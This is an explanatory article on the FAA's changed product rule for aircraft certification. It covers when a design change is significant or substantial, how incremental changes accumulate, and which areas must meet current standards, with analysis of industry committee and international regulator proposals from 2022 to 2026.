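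The applicant starts by naming the baseline product and stating the purpose of the change without engineering detail. The FAA accepts descriptions as short as "thrust increase" or "passenger-to-cargo conversion". The list of changes must be complete, including work for which the applicant plans to reuse data the FAA has already approved, and the applicant must also account for relevant earlier changes to the same aircraft. Model names don't matter because manufacturers choose them for business reasons, and they may not reflect how similar two airplanes are.

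The applicant then checks that the change is not substantial. If the applicant accepts current standards, the classification ends there. Otherwise, it must sort the parts of the project into groups.

Two changes are related if one cannot exist without the other, if they depend on each other, or if one is a prerequisite for the other. In the FAA's example, a manufacturer wants an airliner to carry more passengers. That requires a fuselage plug, an extra section that lengthens the cabin. The plug makes the airplane heavier, which may require more thrust. The longer fuselage, higher weight and higher thrust all serve one goal, so they form one group. A new cabin interior installed at the same time also belongs to the group, because the length of the cabin affects what happens to passengers in an emergency landing and how they get out afterwards.

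Suppose the manufacturer also modernizes the flight deck. The airplane doesn't need new avionics to carry more passengers, so the FAA judges that upgrade separately. In the diagram of this example, the FAA marks a comprehensive flight deck upgrade as typically significant in its own right.

Grouping can change the result for smaller items. If the stretched airplane weighs 6 percent more and has 7 percent more thrust, neither increase would normally be significant by itself, because the threshold for both in the FAA's examples is 10 percent. But the stretch is significant, so current standards apply by default to the whole group, including the areas that the extra weight and thrust affect. An applicant therefore has a reason to argue that some part of the project has its own purpose, and the high-level description from the first step becomes evidence in that argument.

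In its addendum for the FAA, the industry committee that finished its work in July 2026 grouped the changes in a helicopter project the same way. A manufacturer replaces a three-bladed main rotor with a four-bladed one, raises the maximum weight and installs a system that monitors vibration. The rotor and the extra weight form a significant group. The committee classed the monitoring system separately, as not significant, because the helicopter could have the system without the other two changes, or those changes without the system.

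### The three criteria

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration, no longer uses the same principles of construction, or no longer fits the assumptions used to certify it.

The FAA's circular describes a change of general configuration as one that distinguishes the resulting aircraft from other models, for example in performance or in whether major components are interchangeable. Converting a passenger airplane into a freighter counts as such a change when the work includes a cargo door, a redesigned floor, and a net or barrier to hold the freight back in a crash.

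A change to the principles of construction is a change in materials or construction methods that affects the strength or operating characteristics of the whole aircraft and requires extensive reinvestigation to show compliance. The standard example is a switch from metal to composite in the primary structure, the parts that carry the main loads.

The assumptions used for certification are the evaluations and decisions that led to approval of the baseline product's characteristics. They include the methods of showing compliance, the aircraft's permitted speeds, altitudes and weights, its crashworthiness, its role, and any training its pilots need. Pressurizing an unpressurized fuselage or operating a land-based airplane from water invalidates these assumptions.

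Of the 29 significant changes in the circular's table for transport airplanes, 24 invalidate certification assumptions, and 14 of those 24 meet no other criterion. Fourteen of the 29 change the general configuration, and only one, the switch from metal to composite, changes the principles of construction.

The FAA applies all three criteria at the product level, meaning to the whole aircraft, engine or propeller. A product-level change makes the product distinct from other models in ways such as range, payload, speed or design philosophy. A novel way of building one component isn't a product-level change, though the FAA might write a special condition for it. A change to a single system can be one if it alters the aircraft as a whole. The FAA's examples are winglets, slats on the leading edge of the wing, and a switch to fly-by-wire, in which electronic signals replace mechanical links between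 the pilot's controls and the control surfaces.

A significant change is defined as one that makes the product distinct from its baseline, and a product-level change as one that makes it distinct from other models, yet some product-level changes are not significant. Applicants have only the three criteria and the examples to tell which of these changes are significant. According to the FAA's summary of their 2022 recommendations, the international regulators want to add the phrase "at the product level" to the regulation. They also want to give each criterion its own line, because the regulation currently puts general configuration and principles of construction together.

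### Paired examples for airliners

The FAA adopted its tables of examples jointly with the regulators of Brazil, Canada and the European Union. An applicant can look up a proposed change or, if it isn't listed, compare it with changes of a similar type and size. The examples below come from the FAA's tables for transport airplanes.

| Kind of change | Significant | Not significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
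| Fuselage length | A longer or shorter cabin or pressure vessel | A small change in length from reshaping the rear body or nose cone |
| Engines | More than 10% more takeoff or maximum continuous thrust | A different engine in the same position, with less than 10% more thrust and the same principle of propulsion |
| Avionics | Separate systems replaced by a highly integrated one | One integrated system replaced by another |
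| Emergency exits | A new type or number of exits, or a higher passenger limit | Doors downgraded or deactivated, with a matching cut in passenger capacity |
| Primary structure | Metal replaced by composite | Assembled parts replaced by single machined pieces, if the method is well understood |

In most of these pairs, the difference is whether the old evidence still covers the new design. If a manufacturer has shown that a certain number of people can evacuate the airplane, fewer people can presumably get out through proportionately fewer doors. But that evidence doesn't support a higher passenger limit.

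The 10 percent threshold also applies to design weight and cabin pressure. It gives applicants a clear answer, but the notes in the table explain only why a large increase matters, not why the threshold is 10 percent. An airplane with 11 percent more thrust is not obviously a different case from one with 9 percent more.

An entry's classification can change with context. A redesigned floor is not significant by itself, but it is significant as part of a conversion from passengers to cargo. Several other entries depend on a judgment described in the notes. For example, new winglets are significant if they require extensive changes to the wing or aircraft systems, or a new flight manual to cover performance and handling.

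The tables also contain mistakes. In the entry for extra landing gear or axles on a heavier airplane, the column for certification assumptions reads "No", but the note beside it lists invalidated assumptions as part of the reason the change is significant. The circular's main text says a move from land to water operation invalidates assumptions, but the table for small airplanes marks them as still valid when floats are added. Both changes are significant either way because they alter the general configuration. The committee also found one helicopter instrument-flight upgrade in both the significant and the not significant table.

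The committee has proposed revised tables in an addendum it gave the FAA. For the duplicated helicopter entry, a first approval for instrument flight would be significant, but replacing equipment on a helicopter that already has that approval would not. The committee also wants a warning above the tables that the classifications are typical and that combinations of changes or new technology could alter them.

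### What each answer triggers

Each group of changes is classified separately, so one project can include a significant fuselage stretch that must meet current standards and a non-significant flight deck upgrade that may meet older ones. Within a non-significant group, the applicant may propose a different amendment level for each standard. Both kinds of change must meet some standards that the FAA applies retroactively.

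Whether a change is significant also matters when a project runs late, since an application to change an airliner has the same five-year limit as one for a new design. If the applicant needs an extension and the change is significant, the certification basis is updated to include rules adopted since the original application. If the change is not significant, the applicant may keep the existing basis, according to the FAA's circular, unless further design changes make it inadequate. Keeping it could be a considerable advantage for a program that takes seven or eight years.

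### Who proposes and who decides

The applicant proposes a class for each group, and the FAA records its decision in a certification project notification. The FAA may reclassify a change if the design is altered during the certification program in ways that affect the product as a whole.

Applicants can use an optional form, the changed product rule decision record, to make a preliminary determination. The form follows the circular's eight steps, and at the end the applicant ticks "significant" or "not significant" and signs. A project with several groups should have several records. Applicants answer the question of significance only with a yes or no, so the form alone doesn't show which criterion they thought decisive. The FAA also offers a longer template in which the applicant explains why each group is or is not significant, but it is also optional and meant for projects with at least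 one significant change.

When a change is significant, the FAA typically documents the decision in an issue paper, a structured record it uses to track and resolve certification questions. The FAA may keep a less detailed record when it finds that a change is not significant, even though that finding lets the design stay under older standards.

The regulators recommended an advisory board to make decisions more consistent. According to the FAA's summary, the board would evaluate decisions on both significant and substantial changes, and each authority could scale it to its own size. The FAA could set one up without changing any regulation or guidance. Unlike a single project team, the board would see projects from several offices side by side. Its name suggests that it would advise the FAA's certification staff, who would still make the decision.

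Manufacturers want consistency as well, because the classification affects what a planned model will cost. In the committee's 2024 final report to the FAA, the chairs cite an industry survey that showed a need to expand and modernize the guidance. They say better examples of significant changes are essential for predictable decisions. A board that published its reasoning would help, since applicants already classify many changes by comparing them with other changes.

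### Whether a new standard can make a change significant

The regulation and the circular conflict on whether revisions to the regulations can affect a change's significance. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, the FAA considers a change in the context of previous relevant design changes and related revisions to the regulations. In the circular, the FAA tells applicants that the importance of a later amendment cannot make a change significant, although the circular's glossary repeats the regulation's wording.

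The regulation and the circular could be reconciled if the regulation's phrase "to the applicable regulations incorporated in the type certificate" limits it to revisions that the aircraft has already had to meet. But the committee points out in its addendum for the FAA that the agency said otherwise when it adopted the rule in 2000. It wrote that it would consider amendments adopted after the product's most recent certification basis, which counts against the narrower reading. Since the circular is not binding, the regulation should prevail.

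The international regulators argue that a tougher standard adopted after an airplane was certified can invalidate the original certification assumptions. For example, if an airliner receives a new avionics suite that alerts the crew differently, and the FAA has tightened its standard on crew alerts since certifying the airplane, the upgrade could be significant even if it would not qualify without the new standard. The regulators make the same argument about a changed wing and later standards on fuel tank safety.

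The committee disagrees. In its recommendation A20, it asks the FAA to remove the influence of later amendments from the decision, and it gives eight reasons:

- It knows of no case in which a later amendment made a change significant when the design change did not qualify on its own.
- The regulation and the guidance are inconsistent.
- The FAA has other ways to impose important standards on older designs, including part 26 and special conditions.
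- Officials would have no predictable way to judge which amendments are important enough.
- One important amendment would bring in the latest version of every standard for the affected area, which could make safety improvements too expensive.
- When the FAA proposes new standards, it does not assess how they might affect the classification of later design changes.
- A foreign regulator with different standards could reclassify a change that the home regulator had found not significant.
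- Significant changes are product-level changes, and a new standard does not change the product.

Some of these reasons weaken others. If later amendments have never decided a case, the current wording has not deterred anyone from improving an aircraft, and deleting it would change little. The cost argument also leaves out the exceptions, but reclassifying a whole group of changes is still a blunt way to enforce one new standard.

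The committee's more precise alternative would add a condition to section 21.101(b) that stops applicants from using an earlier amendment if it is inadequate. The FAA could then require the new standard on crew alerts without reclassifying the avionics upgrade. The circular's last step already includes a similar check, but the regulation does not state it as a general condition. The FAA dropped the old rule's clause on inadequate standards in 2000 because it expected the new default to make the clause unnecessary. The regulators proposed a similar condition in 2022, according to the FAA's summary. Both sides therefore want the check in the regulation, but they disagree on whether a new standard should also affect the class of the change.

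The two approaches differ in who bears the burden of proof. If a change is significant, the applicant has to justify each older standard it wants to keep in the affected areas. Under the committee's wording, an applicant whose change is not significant keeps the older standards unless someone finds them inadequate. That would presumably be the FAA, though the text doesn't specify, and it would have to make its case standard by standard, much as it did before 2000.

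### The proposed definitions

In the addendum for the FAA, the committee also redefined the main terms using a list of "product key characteristics", the high-level features that define an aircraft and its use. These include physical layout, structural materials, system architecture, maximum weight, passenger limit, handling and minimum crew. Any change that affects a key characteristic would be a product-level change, but it would be significant only if it also changed the baseline product's general configuration, principles of construction or certification assumptions. This clarifies how a product-level change can be not significant.

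| Criterion | Test in the 2016 circular | Test proposed in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General configuration | The change distinguishes the product from other models | The change clearly distinguishes the product from its baseline |
| Principles of construction | New materials or methods affect the whole product's strength or operation and require extensive reinvestigation | New materials or manufacturing processes affect the structural key characteristics, as when a whole wing becomes composite |
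| Assumptions used for certification | The evaluations and decisions behind the original approval no longer hold | Changes to key characteristics create or alter hazards so much that the original compliance approach cannot be reused |

In August 2025, international regulators warned of fewer significant findings under the committee's 2024 definition of a product-level change. The definition seemed to require an effect on both operational and design characteristics, and the regulators thought that either should be enough. The committee replied that it had never intended to require both, and it merged the two lists of characteristics into one.

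That fixed the definition they had objected to, but the number of significant findings probably depends more on the assumptions criterion, because so many of the FAA's examples rest on it. The committee reports a perception that people use this criterion as a "wild card" to class changes as significant. Under the 2024 version, a change invalidated the assumptions if it raised new kinds of hazard for the whole product, or if the old compliance approach could be neither reused nor extrapolated. The 2026 version combines the two conditions, so a change that raises a new hazard engineers can assess with their existing methods would have met the 2024 test but apparently does not meet the new one.

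Another edit, with the opposite effect, removed the word "extrapolated" after regulators objected to it. An applicant can therefore no longer preserve the assumptions by stretching an old compliance approach to fit a new design. It is hard to say which edit would affect more projects.

The revised examples for helicopters show how the new test might work for software. The committee would treat updates to avionics or flight deck software as not significant because they generally create no new hazards for the whole aircraft. This example would not cover updates that affect how the crew interacts with the helicopter or that require new verification methods. MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the nose down, is a reason to be careful about presuming that updates are not significant when software can move the flight controls.

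The committee's 23 voting members received their ballots on June 22, 2026. Sixteen agreed with the addendum as written, and six, including Boeing and Bombardier, agreed with a comment or exception. Nobody voted against it, and Piper did not return a ballot. The members voted on the addendum as a whole, so the count does not measure support for recommendation A20 alone. All 23 came from aviation companies or their trade associations. The international regulators, who hold the opposing view on later amendments, had no vote.

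## When a change needs a new type certificate, and how small changes add up

An applicant has to rule out that a change is substantial before asking whether it is significant. If the change is substantial, the whole aircraft must meet current safety standards and the noise, emissions and fuel efficiency limits for new types. The industry committee warned in its 2024 report for the FAA that some applicants might have to give up useful improvements because their aircraft could not meet those limits.

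### The similarity test

Section 21.19 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), requires an applicant to get a new type certificate when the FAA judges a change in design, power, thrust or weight large enough to need a "substantially complete investigation of compliance". It doesn't give a percentage for how large the change must be.

Under the FAA's 2016 circular, the answer depends on how much of the manufacturer's existing evidence still applies. This evidence includes the tests, calculations and analyses showing that the existing aircraft meets the standards. If most of it does not apply to the changed aircraft, the change requires a substantially complete investigation. To find out, engineers ask whether they could still use the earlier models, methods and approaches in a similarity argument, which is an argument that the new design behaves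 enough like the old one for the old findings to hold.

Suppose a manufacturer has a computer model of how an airliner's wing bends in gusts and has checked it against flight tests. If the manufacturer lengthens the fuselage, engineers can enter the new weights and argue that the airplane is similar enough for the model to still work. If it moves the engines from the wing to the tail, that argument would fail in many areas at once, because the wing bends differently, the rear fuselage carries new loads and the fuel lines take new routes.

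The circular gives five examples of substantial changes to airliners, which the committee went through in its report for the FAA: moving the engines, switching from a high wing to a low one, switching from an all-metal to an all-composite airplane, changing the tail arrangement on a larger airplane, and going from subsonic to supersonic flight. Whether a change is significant or substantial can depend on its extent. Replacing metal with composite in the primary structure is significant, but doing so throughout the airplane is substantial.

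These examples rarely cause disputes. The committee found that manufacturers usually treat a new main configuration as a new airplane and apply for a new certificate without analyzing the change under section 21.19. It also found that limited guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that people sometimes failed to consider the section. Aircraft that change in moderate steps over many years are harder cases. Under the circular, the cumulative effect of a series of changes can require a new certificate, just as a single change can.

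### How small changes add up

To judge whether a change is significant, the applicant compares it with the baseline product, which is one specific configuration. The baseline can include supplemental type certificates, and can be a future configuration if the applicant expects the FAA to approve it before the changed product.

If applicants compared each new model only with the last one, they could transform an aircraft without ever making a significant change. The FAA's circular therefore requires them to include in the comparison earlier changes whose effects accumulate, such as successive increases in thrust, weight or fuselage length.

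In the circular's example, an applicant proposes to make an airplane 5 percent heavier. Earlier projects added 4 percent and 3 percent without upgrading the certification basis, so the FAA counts the new proposal as an increase of about 12 percent. The total is 12.5 percent if each increase applies to an already heavier airplane (1.03 × 1.04 × 1.05 = 1.125). Both totals exceed the 10 percent threshold in the FAA's examples of significant changes, although the latest increase alone does not. Whether the increases are added or compounded could matter in a closer case, since two increases of 4.9 percent add up to 9.8 percent but compound to just over 10 percent.

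The count includes only changes made since the applicant last upgraded the standards for the affected area. Suppose the 3 percent increase came first and the 4 percent increase second.

| When the applicant last upgraded the relevant standards | Increases that count | Compounded total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before all three increases | 3%, 4% and 5% | 12.5% |
| With the 3% increase | 4% and 5% | 9.2% |
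| With the 4% increase | 5% | 5% |

Restarting the count after an upgrade makes sense because the manufacturer has shown that the airplane meets newer standards at its new weight, so the earlier growth matters less. Applicants can also restart the count voluntarily by accepting current standards for a change that didn't require them.

The starting point for adding up changes can differ from one standard to another. The circular gives the example of an X-300 airplane derived from an X-200, itself derived from an X-100. The FAA had let the X-200 keep the X-100's version of the standard on damage tolerance, which concerns how well a structure withstands cracks and other damage, and the X-300 kept it too. An applicant making a further change that affects damage tolerance must therefore consider all relevant changes since the X-100, even if the applicant has adopted newer versions of other standards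 since then.

An applicant who plans to make a larger change in stages should tell the FAA when it first applies, so that the agency can classify the stages together. If the FAA finds that a later application belongs to such a series, it reconsiders the whole series.

The committee applies similar reasoning to supplemental type certificates in its report for the FAA. If two supplemental changes depend on each other, the applicant must assess them as one. If each could exist alone, each gets its own assessment, and the installer is responsible for making sure they are compatible. An aircraft with many independent modifications could therefore end up far from its original design even though no applicant proposed a substantial change.

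### The dispute over the comparison point

Section 21.19 doesn't specify which earlier design to compare a change with. According to the committee, applicants have historically used the baseline product, as they do when deciding whether a change is significant. The international authorities believe the comparison was meant to be with the original design, or with a later one that had gone through a complete investigation.

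Under recommendations published by the FAA in 2022, the reference type design would normally stay fixed at the first certified configuration. A manufacturer could adopt a later configuration as the reference only by showing that the whole aircraft met, without exceptions, every applicable standard in force on the date of application.

Suppose a manufacturer develops three successive models, each 15 percent heavier than the last, and upgrades the relevant structural standards each time. Under the existing count, which restarts with each upgrade, the third model is 15 percent heavier than the second. Compared with the original design, it is 52 percent heavier (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). Upgrading some of the standards would no longer restart the count for section 21.19.

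The authorities want entire aircraft to meet later standards, as a new type would, because those standards address hazards that have emerged over time. If changes were measured against a fixed reference design, a manufacturer that kept enlarging an old aircraft would eventually have to bring all of it up to the later standards or apply for a new certificate.

The committee generally opposes using a reference that differs from the baseline product. It thinks the test should depend on how much compliance work a change requires, and it predicts that a fixed reference would discourage manufacturers from developing their products. It also thinks few manufacturers would recertify a whole aircraft early if they could not keep even one older standard. In 2024 it proposed letting the FAA accept additional references, which could keep some earlier amendments if the design met the safety objectives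 of the latest ones.

Another objection was that one type certificate can cover two original models, each with its own derivatives, and it would make little sense to compare a derivative of one with the other. This is a good point, but the authorities could accept it and still keep fixed references by using a separate one for each original model and its derivatives.

The argument about incentives is less conclusive. A manufacturer near the limit might cancel an improvement, but it would have a strong reason to update old parts that it can currently leave alone. If a reference could include exceptions, manufacturers could restart the count without complying fully, so they would have less reason to comply fully.

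In recommendation A15 of its 2026 addendum for the FAA, the committee moved toward the authorities' position. A certificate could have several reference type designs, but each would have to meet a single amendment level across the whole product. Applicants could still use special conditions, exemptions and findings of equivalent safety, as they can for a new certificate. In return, the required amendment level would stay tied to the original application date even if the project ran late.

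In the committee's example, a manufacturer applies to certify a derivative with a new engine in February 2023, when the latest amendment is 25-148. Completion slips from December 2027 to December 2029, so the effective application date moves to February 2025. The change and the areas it affects must then meet standards up to amendment 25-152, apart from any exceptions. But for the aircraft to become a reference type design, the whole product would need to meet only amendment 25-148. This concession is modest because the reference's standards would lag by two years, while an unaffected part of an airliner can keep its old standards indefinitely.

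A manufacturer could also turn an existing model into a reference. In another of the committee's examples, a model meets the standards up to amendment 25-143, except for three sections where it kept earlier versions. The manufacturer makes two changes to bring those areas into compliance, and the FAA then accepts the updated configuration. If the original test specimens or evidence no longer existed, the manufacturer would have to recreate what it needed.

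### The three-out-of-five method

The authorities also asked for objective criteria for substantial changes. In response, the committee's 2024 report for the FAA proposes five key characteristics and classes a change as substantial if it affects at least three. These are the tests for transport airplanes:

| Key characteristic | What counts |
| --- | --- |
| Main configuration or overall construction | For example, a high wing in place of a low one, engines moved from tail to wing, or an all-composite airframe in place of an all-metal one |
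| Airframe and structure | Any one of: fuselage length changed by more than 40%; fuselage circumference by more than 20%; exposed wing area or either tail area by more than 30%; wing sweep by more than 5 degrees; or certain changes to how the airframe is built |
| Aircraft systems | Accumulated changes to critical systems that extensively affect the overall architecture or critical parts of the crew's interface |
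| Propulsion | Engines that work on a different principle |
| Thrust or weight | Thrust, maximum takeoff weight or both changed by more than 45% |

The committee wants these thresholds in guidance so the FAA can revise them more easily as technology changes. Helicopters would have lower thresholds for some characteristics, such as 20 percent for fuselage length and 35 percent for power or weight. For small airplanes with nine or fewer passenger seats, the committee recommends waiting for a more detailed assessment. Moving an airplane from part 23, for smaller airplanes, to part 25 would require a new certificate regardless of its score.

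In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer redesigns a twin-engine airliner that is 40 meters long and weighs 80 tonnes. The new version is 58 meters long and weighs 120 tonnes. Its exposed wing area grows from 120 to 160 square meters, and its turbofans produce 50 percent more thrust. The new engines sit in the same place as the old ones, and the flight deck and other critical systems change little.

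The fuselage is 45 percent longer and the wing area 33 percent larger, but these changes count once because both belong to the airframe. Weight and thrust are up by 50 percent, which affects a second characteristic. The stretch scores two out of five, so it is significant but not substantial. If the manufacturer also introduced fly-by-wire controls and a highly integrated systems architecture, the score would rise to three and the airplane would need a new certificate.

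The result in such a case could depend on which model the stretch is compared with. If the manufacturer had already put the new controls and systems on an earlier model, the stretch would score two against that model but three against the original.

An appendix to the committee's report applies the method to past projects without naming the airplanes. Two of them, both from its list of projects that were not substantial, show how the results can differ:

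| | Example 6 | Example 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuselage length | +19% | +41% |
| Wing area | +37% (exposed) | +40% |
| Takeoff thrust | +91.5% | +109% |
| Maximum takeoff weight | +88.9% | +66% |
| Systems | Electromechanical instruments replaced by integrated digital avionics | New displays, fly-by-wire spoilers and other changes, without a new overall architecture |
| Score | 3 | 2 |

The committee acknowledges that example 6 would be substantial under its method. The aircraft in example 32 became much longer and more than doubled its thrust, but the change would not be substantial because the committee treats the systems changes as evolutionary. The two scores differ only because of the systems criterion, which has no numerical threshold.

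Three of the 37 transport examples on the list have a score of three, though two of them look like versions of the same airplane. The method may miss some cases of extensive reinvestigation. Another airplane on the list, with a 43 percent larger wing and full fly-by-wire controls, went through full type certification on a new certification basis but scored only two. This case is not conclusive, because the manufacturer may have chosen to recertify more of the airplane than it had to.

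The committee based the thresholds on historical data, design experience and possible future projects. To support the 20 percent threshold for circumference, for example, it cited an airplane whose fuselage diameter had grown by 16 percent without much reinvestigation. But its tables mostly list dimensions and equipment, and don't show how much of the old compliance evidence engineers could reuse, which is what section 21.19 is supposed to measure. The assessment therefore shows that the method matches most past classifications, but it doesn't show that those classifications were right.

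The method would also relax at least one existing classification. The circular classifies replacing a small airplane's piston or turboprop engines with jets as a substantial change. The committee scores that change only two and wants it removed as an automatic trigger.

### The case against a single threshold

The committee used historical growth figures to argue that no single limit on thrust or weight would suit every aircraft:

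- The thrust of the Piper Cub, a light airplane, rose by more than 400 percent between the J-3 and the final version of the PA-18.
- Cessna's 560XL business jet had up to 87 percent more weight and thrust than the first model on its certificate, with a fuselage and wingspan about 20 percent larger.
- Airbus's single-aisle airliners gained about 30 percent in weight and thrust, with a longer fuselage but no other airframe or systems changes.

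The Cub's figure is misleading because the increase spans two type certificates. Within one certificate, the increase was 188 percent, still far above the committee's 45 percent threshold.

The committee concludes from the gap between 87 and 30 percent that the Cessna and Airbus designs would become substantial at different levels of growth. It may be right, but the figures show only how much each manufacturer increased weight and thrust, not how much more it could have increased them before the change became substantial. These classifications also come from a period when applicants compared changes with the baseline product, so they are weak evidence about where to put a threshold measured from the original design.

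The 560XL's figures are close to those of the unnamed example 6. If the two are the same airplane, the committee cites the project in one place as not needing a substantially complete investigation and in another as one the committee's method would class as substantial.

The Grumman AA-5A Cheetah, another light airplane, is a less prominent case but supports the committee better. A supplemental type certificate covered a 73 percent increase in its horsepower with no other changes to the airframe. Much of the evidence about its structure and cabin presumably still applied, so thrust alone is a poor measure of compliance work. The authorities largely agree. The committee quotes their view that the extent of the design change and the resulting reinvestigation should be considered first, and that numbers are only an indication.

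### Relief for existing aircraft

A fixed reference would put some existing aircraft past the limit as soon as the new rule took effect, so the committee proposed exemptions in its 2024 report for the FAA. Section 21.19 would not apply to applications that manufacturers submitted in the first five years after the rule took effect. It would also not apply to certain safety-related changes, changes needed to meet environmental rules, or derivatives for special uses such as firefighting and medical evacuation.

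Further relief, with no end date, would let an aircraft past the limit, or within 10 percent of a relevant threshold, grow by up to 10 percent in each measurable characteristic, such as weight or wing area. The committee argued that manufacturers had invested in these products under the old interpretation and would otherwise lose the value of that work.

The final exemption covers any other change that the FAA finds acceptable. The committee explains it mainly as a way to install equipment that regulators require and to replace obsolete parts. But the proposed wording doesn't limit it to those uses, so the FAA could use it to exempt almost any change from section 21.19.

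### Two drafts of the same section

The committee's 2026 addendum for the FAA would also make the similarity test harder to fail. Under the 2016 circular, a change is substantial if most of the existing evidence no longer applies. Under Recommendation A4, a change would be substantial only if the manufacturer had to re-establish nearly all of its compliance data.

The authorities had advised the committee in October 2025 that a finding engineers have to re-evaluate counts toward a complete investigation, even if they end up relying on the old data. Suppose a redesign changes the loads throughout an airframe, but the original tests had enough margin to cover the new loads. The authorities would count all of that structure as reinvestigated, while the committee's definition could exclude it.

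Recommendation A17 would replace "investigation of compliance" in section 21.19 with "demonstration of compliance". The committee says people confuse an investigation with the preliminary work of finding out how far a change reaches. In 2022, most of the authorities preferred to keep the regulation's wording and explain it better in the guidance.

Recommendation A3 in the addendum has a different draft of section 21.19. A17 changes only that one word, while A3 also adds the reference type design and limits the section to changes that are already significant. In its 2024 report, the committee wanted applicants to check whether a change was substantial before considering whether it was significant.

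Under A3, an airplane could grow gradually without needing a new type certificate. Suppose an airliner is 44 percent heavier than its reference type design and has already passed the thresholds for two other characteristics. The manufacturer upgraded the relevant standards with the last weight increase, so the count for significance has restarted. A further 3 percent increase would make the airplane about 48 percent heavier than its reference and bring its score to three. But that increase would not be significant by itself, so A3 would not require a new certificate. A17 would still apply section 21.19 to the increase, but it would not specify which earlier design to use for comparison.

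## Which parts of the aircraft must meet current standards

By default, current standards apply only to a significant change and the areas it affects, so applicants have a financial interest in defining those areas narrowly. In its 2016 circular, the FAA asks them to justify leaving an area out. In its 2026 addendum for the FAA, the industry committee says that deciding which areas are affected has historically been one of the most contentious parts of the process.

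### Physical and functional effects

An area is affected if the change alters it physically or functionally. When a manufacturer extends a wing, it rebuilds the wing tip, which is a physical effect. Other parts of the airframe may be strong enough to stay as they are, but they carry more load, which the FAA counts as a functional effect. An area can also be a characteristic that belongs to no single part, such as handling, crashworthiness or how quickly people can get out in an emergency.

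Under the circular's working test, an area is affected if it needs a new compliance finding, meaning a new determination that it meets a rule, whichever amendment of the rule applies. An applicant can't exclude an area on the grounds that the rule hasn't changed since the original certification, because the test is whether the old finding still covers the new situation.

Suppose a company adds a fuel tank and a new fuel conditioning unit to an airplane. It doesn't touch the original tanks, but the additions change how fuel moves between tanks and how the airplane measures how much is left. The original tanks are therefore affected, and the whole fuel system may have to meet current standards. In another FAA example, a new cargo door changes the loads on a frame or floor elsewhere in the fuselage.

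Current and older standards can also apply to different aspects of a single component. If a significant change includes a new fitting for a passenger seat, the seat's structure has to meet the current rules on crash loads. The older flammability rule and test results can still apply to the fabric, because the new fitting does not change how it burns.

### The method applied to a winglet

An appendix to the circular gives a step-by-step method for large projects. Its example is an airplane that gets winglets and modified leading-edge slats to improve performance.

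The applicant first lists the physical changes and the rules that apply to them. For example, the electric actuator that moves a slat needs a different mounting structure. The applicant lists the structural rules for the actuator but not the electrical ones, because its electrical system stays the same.

Next, the applicant traces functional effects. The winglets increase the bending force at the root of the wing, so the wing box, the wing's main load-bearing structure, carries more load. In the example, it has enough spare strength to do so without changes to any spar or skin panel, but it is still affected, so the applicant lists the structural rules for it too.

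The applicant lists each rule with its amendment in the existing certification basis and the amendment in force on the date of application. The applicant then merges the lists by rule, because the FAA normally records a certification basis that way.

| Item | Altered physically? | Effect | Rules to list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mounting of the slat actuator | Yes | New structure | Structural |
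| Electrical system in the actuator | No | None | None |
| Wing spars and skins | No | Higher loads | Structural |

The committee's 2024 report for the FAA extends the winglet example. The winglets also affect climb, level flight and handling, so engineers have to adapt the autopilot and the software that helps keep the airplane stable. The FAA's version of the example has placeholders for further effects but doesn't specify them. An applicant who considered only the structural effects would have missed the need to change this software.

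### Secondary changes

Some modifications are needed only because of others. If a manufacturer lengthens a fuselage, for example, it may have to lengthen the control cables that run through it, and the longer cables do the same job as before. The FAA's circular calls such a modification a secondary change if its only purpose is to restore existing functionality or capacity, it achieves nothing on its own, and it creates no need for new operating limits, revised manuals or special conditions.

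Secondary changes do not have to meet current standards because the FAA considers that doing so would not materially improve safety. This is one of the ordinary grounds for an exception, but for a secondary change the applicant needs only a minimal justification. The FAA treats a change as not secondary if its status is unclear or if meeting a later amendment would materially improve safety.

In 2022 the international regulators recommended removing the concept from the guidance. Their recommendations, published by the FAA, don't include a reason. One plausible reason is that the concept requires the least evidence where new and old parts meet, which is where unexpected interactions are likely.

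Removing it might not change the applicable standards much. An applicant could still request the underlying exception, but would presumably have to argue for it more fully. The committee's addendum for the FAA gives the example of an airliner with a new engine. The manufacturer seeks an exception for local adaptations to existing systems, partly because they add no capacity or capability, which is close to the definition of a secondary change.

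### The criticism after the 737 MAX

In 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and other experts, examined how the FAA had certified the 737 MAX's flight control system. The panel criticized assessing changes part by part because this can miss how systems interact with one another and with the crew. It wanted regulators to evaluate each change from the perspective of the whole aircraft, and Congress used similar language in the 2020 law.

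The committee's addendum gives the example of an applicant who replaces one cockpit display. If only direct physical effects count, the affected area is the display, its bracket and the nearby wiring. An assessment limited to those parts might not show that a display failure could mislead the pilots or disturb other systems.

The FAA's circular takes some account of interactions, since its definition of an affected area includes functional effects and handling. But applicants have to identify the interactions on their own. None of the circular's six sample questions for finding affected areas mentions the crew. In 2024 the committee proposed adding the flight deck and human factors to one of those questions.

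### Assessing the whole aircraft

In 2022, the international regulators proposed starting from the assumption that any change could interact with any other part of the aircraft. They recommended that applicants use system safety analysis to assess a change's effects on the whole aircraft, with effort proportional to the change's impact. They thought the authorities could introduce this approach through guidance, without changing the regulation.

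The committee turned the idea into a procedure in its 2024 report for the FAA. Applicants would make a rough list of affected characteristics at the start of the project and refine the list as the design matured. They would work down from the aircraft to its components and back up, because a discovery at one level can reveal an effect at another. They would then check the list against the safety analysis, which records how each function can fail and which systems contribute to the failure.

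The committee also considered cost when setting the boundary of the affected area. Its winglet example includes section 25.571, the rule on fatigue and damage tolerance, which covers all of an airplane's principal structural elements. The committee judged that compliance throughout the airplane would be impractical, so it proposed limiting the affected area for that rule to the wing spar.

The international regulators rejected this approach in August 2025. They wanted applicants to work out what a change affects first, then request exceptions where meeting current standards would be impractical. The order matters even if the applicant ends up with the same standards, because an applicant who requests an exception has to defend it for a named area and rule, while an area left out at the start may get no further scrutiny. The committee accepted the objection.

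Its 2026 addendum for the FAA sorts every component, function and characteristic into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | In the affected area? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly affected | The applicant alters it intentionally | Yes |
| Indirectly affected | The applicant leaves it alone, but the conditions it experiences have clearly changed | Yes |
| Undetermined | Its conditions may have changed | Yes, unless an investigation shows that they haven't |
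| Unaffected | Its conditions are the same as before | No |

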